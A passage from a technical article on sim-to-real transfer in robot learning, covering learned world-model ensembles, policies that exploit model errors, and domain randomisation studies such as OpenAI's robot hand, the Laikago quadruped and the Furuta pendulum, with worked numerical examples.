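where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly it bets. If τ is 0.40, m is 0.50, v is 0.20 and λ is 1, the stake is 0.5. After the trial, the simulators that predicted the score well gain influence over the next bet. The final estimate is the average of the real scores, weighted by the stakes.

Simulated scores never enter this average directly, but they can still shift it towards the value they predict. Once τ is close to m, the stakes become small and further real results hardly change the estimate. This can help or harm the estimate, depending on how accurate the prediction is.

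Mahboob and colleagues tried the method on a small arm that had to move a bucket about 10 cm. They used 119 real trials to establish the arm's true average error, then compared estimates from 90 runs of 30 consecutive trials taken from the same 119. Most banks gave more accurate estimates than a plain average, especially towards the end of a run, even though they contained generic probability distributions rather than simulations of the arm. A deliberately one-sided bank did not help. The runs overlapped heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests. The researchers have no guarantee yet of how close their practical bets come to the ideal ones.

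A follow-up by Chen and Weng (2026), *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, produces a confidence interval instead of a single estimate. They proved that the interval contains the true average with the stated probability whatever simulators are in the bank, so bad simulators can widen it but not invalidate it. Unlike SPOTA's 95% bound, the interval also remains valid if the engineer checks it after every trial and stops once it is narrow enough.

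These guarantees apply to a policy chosen before the real trials begin. Suppose an engineer gives ten equally good policies 40 real trials each, and single returns have a standard deviation of 200. Each policy's average return then has a standard error of about 32. The policy with the highest average will look about 49 points better than it is, on average, which is nearly the threshold of 50 that SPOTA used on the ball balancer. Testing that policy again on new trials removes this bias.

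## When the simulator is itself learned: ensembles of neural models

In the methods described so far, people wrote the simulator's equations. An engineer can instead record a robot at work and train a neural network to predict what happens next. Researchers call such a network a dynamics model or, more recently, a world model, and they call the trials inside it imagined trials. This approach is useful where the physics is hard to write down. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a bag of gravel, a drinks can that buckles as its tab opens, and a T-shirt being folded.

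### Wrong where the data are thin

The recordings consist of transitions. Each one lists the robot's state s, the action a that it took, and the state s′ a moment later. Training adjusts the network f to reduce the average of

‖s′ − (s + f(s, a))‖²

so f learns the change from one moment to the next. To run an imagined trial, the program starts from some state, gets an action from the policy, adds the predicted change and repeats.

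The recordings constrain the network only near the states and actions they contain. Engineers normally check the network on recordings held back from training, but those come from the same old policy and cover the same states. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that policy search steers towards states where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate.

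Selection alone can cause this. Suppose a thousand policies would all earn a return of 600 on the robot, as in the earlier example. The model's errors in predicted return have a standard deviation of 10 for the 990 policies that stay near the recorded states and 200 for the ten that leave them. The highest predicted return averages about 632 among the 990 and about 908 among the ten. The policy with the highest prediction overall is one of the ten more than 99% of the time.

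### PILCO: a model that reports its own uncertainty

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) calls this problem model bias, meaning the assumption that a learned model resembles the real system closely enough. Many curves can pass through a handful of data points. If the engineer picks one, its predictions beyond the data are essentially arbitrary, but the planner treats them as certain.

PILCO uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. The variance is small near the data and grows away from them. PILCO carries this uncertainty forward from step to step, so a plan that leads into unfamiliar states ends with a wide spread of possible outcomes. The cost at each moment is

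1 − exp(−d²/w²)

where d is the distance from the target and w sets how close counts as close. Suppose a plan should end exactly on target, but with a standard deviation of s in one direction. Its expected cost at the end is then 1 − 1/√(1 + 2s²/w²). That is 0 for a certain prediction, 0.42 for s = w and 0.77 for s = 3w, so a plan that looks perfect only because the model is guessing scores badly.

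Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a freely hanging pendulum. It learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it after a handful of trials, totalling 17.5 seconds of movement. When they repeated the task in simulation using only the model's mean predictions, without the variance, learning failed. The first recordings contained no states near the upright position. Far from its data, the model's mean prediction is that nothing changes, so without the variance the planner used a model in which the pendulum stayed still in mid-air.

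### Twenty networks, one set of recordings

Gaussian processes have mostly worked on systems with few dimensions, so Kurutach and colleagues replaced the single probabilistic model with several ordinary neural networks. Their method, ME-TRPO, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy on the target robot for 3,000 time steps (6,000 for a humanoid) and add the results to the recordings.
2. Train every network on the recordings.
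3. Improve the policy in imagined trials until a stopping test fails, then return to step 1.

The target robots were themselves MuJoCo simulations, including the hopper and half-cheetah that EPOpt used, an ant and a humanoid.

All the networks have the same structure and learn from the same recordings. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Training pushes them towards the same answer near the recorded states but not elsewhere, so their predictions tend to differ away from those states.

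At every step of an imagined trial, the program picks one of the networks at random to predict the next state. Averaging over models helps because an exploit has to work in enough of them, and switching within a trial makes exploitation harder still. Suppose an exploit works in one network out of five and takes ten consecutive steps. If each trial used one network throughout, the exploit would work in a fifth of trials. With switching, the right network would come up ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts.

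Kurutach and colleagues compared several ways of using five networks. Switching between networks at every step was the most robust across tasks. Keeping one network for a whole trial left more room for overfitting. Using the mean or median of the five predictions did not prevent overfitting either, since performance on the half-cheetah fell late in training.

Switching can also hide a risk. Suppose each network's predicted position drifts by a constant amount per step, with a standard deviation of 1 mm across networks. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of the predicted positions is 100 mm if each trial keeps one network, but only about 10 mm if trials switch networks at every step, because the drifts partly cancel. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge a similar weakness in PILCO, which treats the model's uncertainty as fresh noise at every step and can therefore underestimate it.

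### Stopping by majority

ME-TRPO's stopping test runs after every five policy updates. It computes

share improved = (number of networks in which the policy's return has risen) / (number of networks)

and training continues while this share is above 70%. With five networks, at least four must show an improvement. A single failure does not end the round, but if the policy keeps failing for 25 updates, the program stops and collects new data from the target robot.

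The researchers compared 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks. Performance kept improving as the number grew, most noticeably on the half-cheetah and the ant, whose motion is harder to model. With a single network, the simulated swimmer's predicted return rose during each round of policy training while its return on the target robot fell. The full method matched the performance of algorithms without a learned model using about a hundredth of the data, but training the networks took time, with a humanoid run lasting about 100 hours on one graphics card.

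They also tried stopping training according to the policy's true return on the target robot, which a real user would not know. Surprisingly, this was not the best rule, because it stopped too early. The robot then explored less, and the next recordings produced a worse model. A policy trained somewhat too long at least collects data from the states that the model gets wrong.

### Counting improvements and measuring gaps

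SPOTA's stopping rule also uses several simulators to judge a policy, but it asks how much better another policy could do. The two tests differ in the following ways:

| | ME-TRPO | SPOTA |
|---|---|---|
| Policies compared | The policy before and after recent updates | The candidate and retrained copies of it |
| Simulators used for the test | The same ones as in training | Newly drawn ones |
| Training stops when | 70% of models or fewer keep showing improvement | The upper bound on the average gap is at most β |
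| After stopping | Collects real data and trains again | Keeps the candidate |

ME-TRPO's test takes much less computation than SPOTA's, because it only runs the policy in each network, whereas SPOTA trains 20 reference policies. But it counts the networks in which the policy improved and ignores the size of the changes. If an update gains 1 point in four networks and loses 300 in the fifth, the share of networks showing improvement is 80% and training continues, even though the average return has fallen by about 59. The test also can't distinguish a good policy from a mediocre one that has stopped improving. SPOTA can, if its reference policies do better than the candidate, but they can get stuck where the candidate did.

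Testing the policy on the training simulators is also a weakness, because the policy has already had the chance to fit all of them. With few networks, the result also depends more on luck. If further updates made no real difference and each network were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, at least four out of five would show a gain 19% of the time, while at least 15 out of 20 would do so only 2% of the time.

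That calculation wrongly assumes that the networks err independently. Twenty networks fitted to the same recordings vary much less than twenty independent samples of what the robot might be like. Adding networks averages out the errors specific to each one but doesn't fill gaps in the data. Kurutach and colleagues also left contact information out of the state, so in four of their six tasks no network received a direct signal of whether a foot was touching the ground. If every network wrongly predicts that leaning forward makes the hopper faster, all of them will show an improvement as it leans further, so the test will pass every time.

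SPOTA would also miss such a shared error. ME-TRPO could detect it during the next 3,000 steps on the target robot, but on real hardware the robot would have to fall first.

### Shorter imagined trials

An alternative to stopping policy training earlier is to stop each imagined trial earlier, before its errors build up. If every step enlarged the error by 2%, for instance, the error would be 1.3 times as large after 15 steps, 52 times after 200 and about 20,000 times after 500.

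*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents MBPO, an algorithm that uses short imagined trials even when the task is long. It starts each trial from a state that the target robot actually visited and runs it for only a few steps. Together, many short trials from different starting points can cover a long task. The learning algorithm also estimates the rewards that would follow each trial, so it doesn't need to simulate them.

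On the hopper, the best schedule lengthened the imagined trials from one step to 15 as training progressed. Single-step trials gave much of the same benefit. Trials of 200 steps gave worse results, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and trials of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On the ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm without a model did after three million.

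To check whether the policy was exploiting the model, Janner and colleagues then ran a trained hopper policy in both the model and the target environment. The returns were highly correlated. Across the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the return, whereas exploitation would lead it to overestimate. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated robots with low-dimensional states and regular access to fresh data.

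*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) works out how long a safe horizon can be. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that practically every imperfect model is exploitable when policies can vary continuously, even among policies close to the best. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly or give them all the same score.

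Large reversals are avoidable if the horizon is short. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model and reality cannot disagree by more than ε in both directions about any pair of policies as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter under discount factor γ. On the right side, δ is the largest error in the model's probability for any outcome of a single step. For ε = 1, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so a horizon ten times longer requires an error about a hundred times smaller. The ball balancer's γ of 0.999 corresponds to 1,000 steps, which would require an error of about one in a million. Many tasks tolerate much larger errors, but no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the task.

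### Penalties for uncertainty

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, let imagined trials run on but make unfamiliar states unattractive. They suit cases where the engineer has a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more while training. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how cautious the policy should be. With an ensemble, the disagreement between its predictions can serve as the measure of uncertainty. MOReL instead sends the imagined robot into a state it can't leave whenever the uncertainty is too high. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, MOReL comes with strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

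Suppose a policy waves its gripper near a box, and one network out of five predicts that the box jumps into the gripper. The disagreement is large, so the penalty cancels the reward. If all five predict the jump, they agree, so the penalty is close to zero and the policy keeps its reward. A disagreement penalty therefore protects against errors that differ between networks but not against errors they share, which ME-TRPO's stopping test also misses.

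A recent variant, *HaWMPO* (2026), trains a separate model to recognise unrealistic predictions. This model gives each short clip of generated video a "hallucination score", and the method uses the score to adjust the reward. It doesn't require an ensemble, but it works only for the kinds of error that the scoring model can recognise.

### Robots trained inside generated video

The newest world models predict camera images instead of joint angles and positions. Some have billions of parameters, so an ensemble of 20 takes a lot of compute. Policies exploit these models too, and the survey *World Models* (2026) still calls model exploitation a central concern. It lists short imagined trials among the common remedies. *PlayWorld* (2026) adds that when a robot handles objects, small errors in predicting contact can quickly turn into hallucinated events, which makes rankings of policies inconsistent.

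Amigo and colleagues documented two such exploits while training a Unitree G1 humanoid to pick up a box by its handle. Their 1.4-billion-parameter world model was first trained on 16.5 hours of recordings in which the robot moved about and handled the box without a fixed task. In one exploit, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand drew the box towards it from a distance, without touching it. The flaw resembles the one in the hide-and-seek game, but it is in the learned model rather than in any line of code.

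The team corrected the model with further recordings, and the final policy they trained in it lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts. Policies they trained in a much smaller world model failed in all 30 real attempts across this task and two others, pushing a T-shaped block and pushing a cube into a goal.

The smaller model was also overconfident. Amigo and colleagues drew eight predictions for each of 64 recorded sequences and compared the spread of the predictions with their actual error. The ratio of spread to error was 0.665 for the large model and 0.275 for the small one, where 1 would be a match. The small model's error was therefore about 3.6 times the spread, so an uncertainty penalty based on that spread would have been much too weak.

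Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, used a video model with about five billion parameters to train policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. The tasks, such as moving objects around a table, came from the simulated benchmark LIBERO. During training, the success rate in the video model could keep rising while the success rate in the benchmark lagged behind. One cause is that the changing policy visits states that were not in the video model's training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also says that a fixed learned simulator fails most often in such states.

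Besides updating the video model, Jiang and colleagues shortened the stretch it had to predict, much as Janner and colleagues had done. They started some imagined trials just before the point where the policy usually failed, such as the moment of grasping. In trials that started from the beginning, the model's errors had often built up by that point, and it could show a successful grasp where the real one failed. Without the late starts, average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks dropped slightly, from 82.5% to 79.7%.

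They also tested the complete method on two real arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task:

| Policy | Franka Panda | AgileX Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in a world model | 51% | 16% |
| Trained with WMPO, an earlier method | 64% | 19% |
| Trained with WoVR | 80% | 29% |

Training in an imperfect video model can therefore improve a real robot's performance. The advantage over WMPO on the Franka is unlikely to be due to chance variation between trials, but it could be on the Piper, which is less precise.

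### Models that predict success whatever the robot does

Exploits like the teleporting box depend on specific errors that a policy has to find. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a more general error. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by releasing the object too early, and carried out the altered versions to see which ones failed. Then they used world models to predict the outcomes.

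On one group of LIBERO tasks, a released model gave 79% of 484 verified failures a value above 0.5, on a scale where higher means more likely to succeed. The average value was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for the matching successes, and the model distinguished the two no better than chance. On a real Franka arm that had to pick up and place a cup, another model's predicted images resembled a success more than the actual failure in 65 of 71 failed attempts. That count probably overstates how often the model predicted success, because in a smaller test with 15 failures, the same measure counted 13 predictions as successes, while a majority of three human raters counted only eight.

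Training data are a likely cause. If every recorded situation comes with only one action, a model can fit the data perfectly while ignoring actions. For instance, it can learn that a cup near the gripper soon rises, without learning that the gripper has to close. *MiraBench* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a video model that generated a robot cleanly lifting a milk carton when the instruction said the robot fails to lift it. The model was trained mostly on successful attempts.

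Making the predictions more pessimistic doesn't necessarily help. On another group of LIBERO tasks, the released model in Xu and colleagues' study gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99.7% of successes. A policy trained on those values would learn almost nothing about which actions work. Fine-tuning on verified failures made the model better at telling successes from failures on some tasks, but not on this group.

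Xu and colleagues tested fixed sequences of actions, not policies optimised against the models, so their results don't measure how much a policy would gain from exploiting these models. But they found the same weak response to actions in four released models from two families. The models in such an ensemble could all predict that a failing grasp succeeds, and then neither a vote nor a disagreement penalty would detect the mistake.

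## How much to randomise: a robot hand, a quadruped and a pendulum

Anyone who randomises a simulator has to decide how far each parameter may vary. SPOTA starts from ranges that have already been chosen, and the simulation optimisation bias doesn't show whether they are wide enough. The bias can be zero even when the range is far too narrow, as in the catapult example where every simulator represented Mars.

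### Too narrow and too wide

Take a wheeled robot that drives towards a wall and brakes when it is half a metre away. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(2μg · 0.5)

where μ is the friction coefficient of the floor and g is 9.81 m/s². On the real floor μ is 0.6, so the limit is 2.43 m/s. If the policy can't sense the floor and a collision costs far more than a slow trip, training settles on the limit for the most slippery floor in its range:

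| Friction in training | Speed learned | On the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2.62 m/s | Needs 58 cm to stop, so it hits the wall |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2.21 m/s | Stops in 42 cm |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.99 m/s | Stops in 8 cm |
| 0 to 1.0 | 0 | Never sets off |

The robot crashes if the range of floor friction used in training excludes the real floor's value, and it moves too cautiously if the range is very wide. If the range includes zero friction, training produces no useful policy.

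A robot with memory could avoid much of this loss. It could tap its brakes early on, work out how slippery the floor is and then choose its speed.

### A hand that turns a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had to turn a block in its palm to one goal orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal or reached 50 goals. The policy was a recurrent network, with a memory of what had happened so far in the trial.

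Besides the look of the camera images, the team randomised three groups of things:

- **Physics.** They multiplied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, joint damping by 0.3 to 3 and the block's size by 0.95 to 1.05. They also varied the strength of the motors, the joint limits and gravity.
- **Effects missing from the simulator.** They added a simple model of backlash, delays, errors in carrying out commands, tracking markers that briefly froze, and small random pushes on the block.
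- **Observation noise.** Some measurement errors stayed the same throughout a trial and others changed at every step.

They then trained further policies with one or all of these groups left out, and ran each policy ten times on the real hand. They interleaved the trials so that any wear would affect all the policies alike. The numbers of goals reached in a row were:

| Left out of training | Median | Mean | Best trial |
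|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| Physics | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Missing effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| All three | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

Ten trials are too few to show that observation noise helped, since the two means differ by only about half a standard error. The differences for physics and for the missing effects are nearly three standard errors. However, each row is a single trained policy, so another training run might have given different results.

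Training without approximations of the effects missing from the simulator did as much harm as training without varied physics. The team still missed some structural errors. For example, the block's edges sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand lacked. Even the policy trained with all the randomisations achieved a median of only 13 goals on the real hand, compared with 50 in simulation.

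Randomising also made training take much longer. The policy needed about three years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing, to learn the task in the plain simulator. It needed about 100 years, or 50 hours of computing, to reach the same level in the randomised one.

Memory seems to have mattered too. A policy without it reached a median of 3.5 goals on the real hand, though the team ran those trials at a different time. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the team could tell in 80% of cases from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

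### Widening the ranges automatically

The team had chosen these ranges by hand over months of trial and error. For OpenAI's next project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a program chose them. Automatic domain randomisation works as follows:

1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated on the real hand.
2. Pick one parameter, set it to the upper or lower end of its current range, and draw all the others from theirs.
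3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
4. After enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outwards. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

Meanwhile, the policy trains on simulators drawn from the current ranges. For d parameters, the paper measures overall width as

width = [ln(u₁ − l₁) + … + ln(u_d − l_d)] / d

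where u and l are the upper and lower ends of each range. Doubling every range adds ln 2, or about 0.69. The results on the block task were:

| Training | Width | Mean goals, simulated | Mean goals, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 13.8 days | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
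| Automatic, longest and largest run | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days, because only their randomisation ranges differed. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average as the hand-chosen ones, and the policy trained on them reached about five times as many goals on the real hand. It scored slightly lower in simulation because all the simulated tests used the hand-chosen ranges, on which the other policy had trained.

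The rest of the table is weaker evidence for width, because the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

The hand-chosen ranges worked in 2018, but when the team later reran the original 2018 policy on the real hand, its average had fallen from 18.8 goals to 4.0. They attribute the drop to changes in both the hardware and the simulation. The hardware is the likelier cause, because a new simulator can't change how an already trained policy behaves on a real hand. Randomisation ranges tuned closely to one machine can stop fitting it after a few repairs.

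On the Rubik's cube itself, the best policy used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. It completed a full scramble of 43 moves in two of ten trials, and at least half of the scramble in six of the ten. The policy with hand-chosen ranges never got halfway. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras supplied the angles instead, the best policy completed half the scramble twice but never finished it.

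By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², a far wider range than the hand would meet. The policy adapted during the trial, though training on such a range might be expected to make it overly cautious. In simulation, its first turn of the whole cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4 seconds, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory.

Starting with narrow ranges also helped, since policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges learned more slowly the wider the ranges were. The team had also improved the simulated tendons and recalibrated the hand, which raised performance significantly, so the automatic method did not replace careful modelling.

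### A quadruped that walked without it

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained trotting and pacing policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, in one fixed simulator. Both gaits worked on the real robot. An earlier team had trained the same model of robot with randomised physics and still needed extra adaptation on the hardware.

They examined two design choices as possible reasons. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier one had not. Their motors also acted as much softer springs, with a stiffness K_p of 40 instead of 220. If a foot lands early and stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target, a stiffness of 40 produces a torque of 4 newton metres, while 160, the highest value they could use safely, produces 16. When the simulator gets the timing of a footfall wrong, a soft leg therefore gives way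 instead of pushing back hard against the ground.

To test this, they undid each choice, with and without randomisation. The randomised simulators varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, stiffness by 20 units either way and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The figures below are the largest disturbances the policies survived in simulation, averaged over three training runs:

| Policy | Extra mass | Sideways push | Delay | Real robot |
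|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, standard design | 20 kg | 43 N | 17 ms | Succeeds |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 22 N | 12 ms | Fails |
| Same, randomised | 9 kg | 13 N | 38 ms | Fails |
| Trotting, standard design | 9 kg | 50 N | 17 ms | Succeeds |
| Trotting, stiff motors | 18 kg | 18 N | 17 ms | Fails |
| Same, randomised | 8 kg | 12 N | 41 ms | Fails |

Randomisation did not fix either design. Without a velocity estimate, the robot fell sideways even after training with sideways pushes. Policies trained with randomisation tolerated more than twice as much delay, but the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds. They also mostly coped worse with extra mass and pushes. With the standard design, randomisation lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

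Xie and colleagues conclude that randomisation was neither necessary nor sufficient in their setting. They recommend testing a policy in simulation to find which parameter errors it can't handle, then randomising only those parameters. A policy trained with only the delay randomised, up to 20 milliseconds, coped with a delay of 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot.

Their success did involve smoothing the commands on the hardware, updating them more often than in training, and correcting the velocity estimate by hand when the robot drifted. They tested only one policy per gait on the robot, and the robot managed an uphill slope of 4°, compared with 11° to 13° in simulation.

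### What defenders of randomisation can answer

The paper's own discussion includes much of the case for randomisation. It states that another quadruped, the Ghost Minitaur, needed randomised delay because its control loop was slow, and that robots crossing rough ground without cameras need varied terrain in training. It also predicts a larger reality gap for running and jumping. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that later work on legged robots widely adopted the Minitaur team's method of randomising mass, friction, motor strength and delay.

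The hand is a harder case for Xie and colleagues' argument. Its policy constantly made and broke contact with a loose object, and omitting the randomised physics from training cut its average from 18.8 goals to 3.5. No one has shown that a better choice of sensors or motor stiffness would have helped the hand as much as randomisation did.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much an engineer can find out in advance. A simulated test can show that a policy is sensitive to delay only if the simulator allows delay to be varied. Someone who knows the machine well can add the few variations that matter and avoid the drawbacks of randomising the rest. With a new or complicated machine, randomising many parameters can protect against errors the engineer hasn't identified, but the Laikago results suggest that the drawbacks can be large.

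### Letting the real machine choose

A third option is to adjust the ranges using real trials. Muratore and colleagues do this with Bayesian domain randomisation (BayRn), described in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*. They tried it on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole hangs freely from the arm's end. The policy has six seconds to swing the pole up and balance it.

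BayRn doesn't search for the true masses and lengths. It searches for the distribution that produces the best policy, which here means choosing eight numbers: a mean and a variance for the mass and length of both the arm and the pole. The steps are:

1. Draw several sets of the eight numbers at random from broad limits.
2. Train one policy on each resulting distribution.
3. Run each policy on the real pendulum and record its average return.
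4. Fit a Gaussian process, the kind of model that PILCO used, to predict the real return from the eight numbers, with a measure of uncertainty.
5. Choose the set with the highest expected improvement, train a policy on it, run it on the pendulum and update the model.
6. Repeat step 5 until the real return passes a threshold or the budget runs out, then train a final policy on the distribution that the model rates best.

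The expected improvement is the average amount by which a new result would beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the best return is 400, a distribution with a predicted return of 410 and a standard deviation of 10 has an expected improvement of about 11. A distribution with a predicted return of 390 and a standard deviation of 60 has an expected improvement of about 19, so BayRn tries it first, even though its return will probably be below 400.

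The team trained 20 policies with each of four methods and ran each policy five times on the real pendulum. Policies trained without randomisation failed completely, though they had solved the task in simulation. The median policy succeeded with fixed randomisation ranges, with BayRn and with the rival method SimOpt. Results with fixed ranges were much less consistent, but the team had drawn those ranges at random for each policy, so a carefully chosen fixed range might have done better.

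BayRn's final distributions were narrow, with standard deviations between 1% and 5% of their means, and the means were within about 5% of the manufacturer's values. Muratore and colleagues suspect that these small differences explain why the policies trained without randomisation failed. They didn't train a policy at BayRn's final means with no variation, which would have shown whether BayRn's policies did better because of the corrected values or because of the randomisation.

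### Matching movements instead of returns

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) introduces SimOpt. This method trains a policy on an initial distribution of simulator parameters, then runs it a few times on the robot and in thousands of simulators with different parameters. It then shifts the distribution towards the simulators whose movements best match the real ones. It limits the size of each shift so that the new simulators stay close to those the policy was trained on.

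A real robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It missed at first, but after two updates, with three real trials each, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Another arm opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one update.

Chebotar and colleagues also simulated the drawer task to test the effect of a wide range. When the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer. A policy trained at 10 cm reached the handle but never pulled the drawer open. All the policies trained for 200 updates, so this one may only have needed more training, as with OpenAI's hand. SimOpt avoided the problem by moving a narrow range instead of widening it, and took five rounds to adapt to a cabinet 22 cm from where training had started.

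SimOpt needs recordings of the real movement, whereas BayRn needs only a score. Muratore and colleagues could therefore use BayRn, but not SimOpt, to make a robot arm swing a ball into a cup without recording any sensor data. BayRn's score also reflects every difference between simulator and reality, including physics that no parameter represents. BayRn can settle on incorrect masses that still produce a working policy. But a score gives little information about which parameter to change, so BayRn works poorly when there are many parameters.

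Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022), in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, compared these two methods with DROID and DROPO, which fit the distribution to a fixed set of recordings. They used four simulated robots, with another simulator in place of reality and at most five short trials in it, or about ten seconds of data. Their main findings were:

- SimOpt solved all four tasks when the only errors were in parameters it could adjust. With noisy measurements, or with some parameters fixed 20% too low, it struggled on the humanoid, where a bad intermediate policy collected poor data for the next update.
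- BayRn fell short with eight or more parameters, and the team didn't run it on the humanoid, which had 30. But it did best on the one-legged hopper when one parameter was fixed at a wrong value.
- DROPO had the best average return, though it needed more tuning and complete measurements of the robot's state.
- DROID's distributions shrank to almost a single point, so it was no longer randomising.

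Two of the benchmark's authors had led the work on DROPO, and each result averages only three runs. Fixing parameters 20% too low is only a mild test of missing physics, as was fixing the mass in the EPOpt experiments.

### When randomisation provably helps

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that a policy trained in randomised simulators can do well on a real system without any real data. They measure its loss as how far it falls short of the best policy for that system over a task of H steps. Under their conditions, the total loss grows no faster than about √H, so for a task four times as long, the bound on total loss roughly doubles and the bound on average loss per step roughly halves. If there are finitely many simulators and they are easy to tell apart, the total loss grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of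 H.

The proof relies on the policy having memory, so that it can spend some time finding out which simulator it is in and then act almost as well as if it had known from the start. The result holds only if training finds the best possible policy, the real system is one of the simulators (which rules out structural error), and the policy can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. The last condition fails for a hand that can't pick up a block it has dropped. When this condition fails, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst possible rate.

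More simulators also weaken the guarantee. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reports that the bound for distinct simulators grows with the cube of their number, so ten times as many make it at least a thousand times larger. The paper also proves that a distribution fitted to enough real data, as in DROPO, converges to the true parameters. Its main assumptions are that the simulator can represent the real system and that the system's parameters can be distinguished from the data. As the data grow, the fitted distribution narrows to a single point, so the theorem supports randomisation only while real data are scarce.

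For linear systems with quadratic costs, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, worked out how wide the range should be. They estimate the parameters from N experiments and then randomise around the estimate. With one unknown parameter, their bound has roughly the form

extra cost ≤ a/N + 2 · (variance of the range) · (sensitivity)

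where a is a constant and the sensitivity measures how much a wrong parameter value harms the controller. Doubling the width of the range quadruples the second term. If the range covers only the values that the data leave plausible, its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and so does the whole bound. No method can improve on that rate. Simply trusting the estimate achieves it too, so the benefit of randomising should appear when data are scarce. Numerical experiments support this, but the researchers haven't proved it. With very little data, planning for the worst plausible system worked better still.

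Their result covers continuous commands such as voltages. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that all known bounds require a finite set of actions. This overlooks the linear case, but most robots still lack a bound that allows continuous actions.

None of these results guarantees safety. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a system with a limit on a quantity such as the average number of collisions. The policy trained on randomised simulators exceeds this limit on the real system, however close the simulators are to reality and whatever distribution they are drawn from. The most rewarding action stays just within the limit in training but goes just over it in reality.

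### Current practice

Engineers in 2026 mostly measure first and randomise what remains uncertain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends this for tasks that need speed or precision, and *Physical AI* gives similar advice. Both also recommend varying related parameters together, because drawing them independently can produce combinations that no real machine would have.

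For humanoids, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with the team's preferred ranges and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The team had tuned its preferred ranges for this robot, so their smaller error is not surprising, but the larger errors with both narrower and wider ranges fit the braking example.

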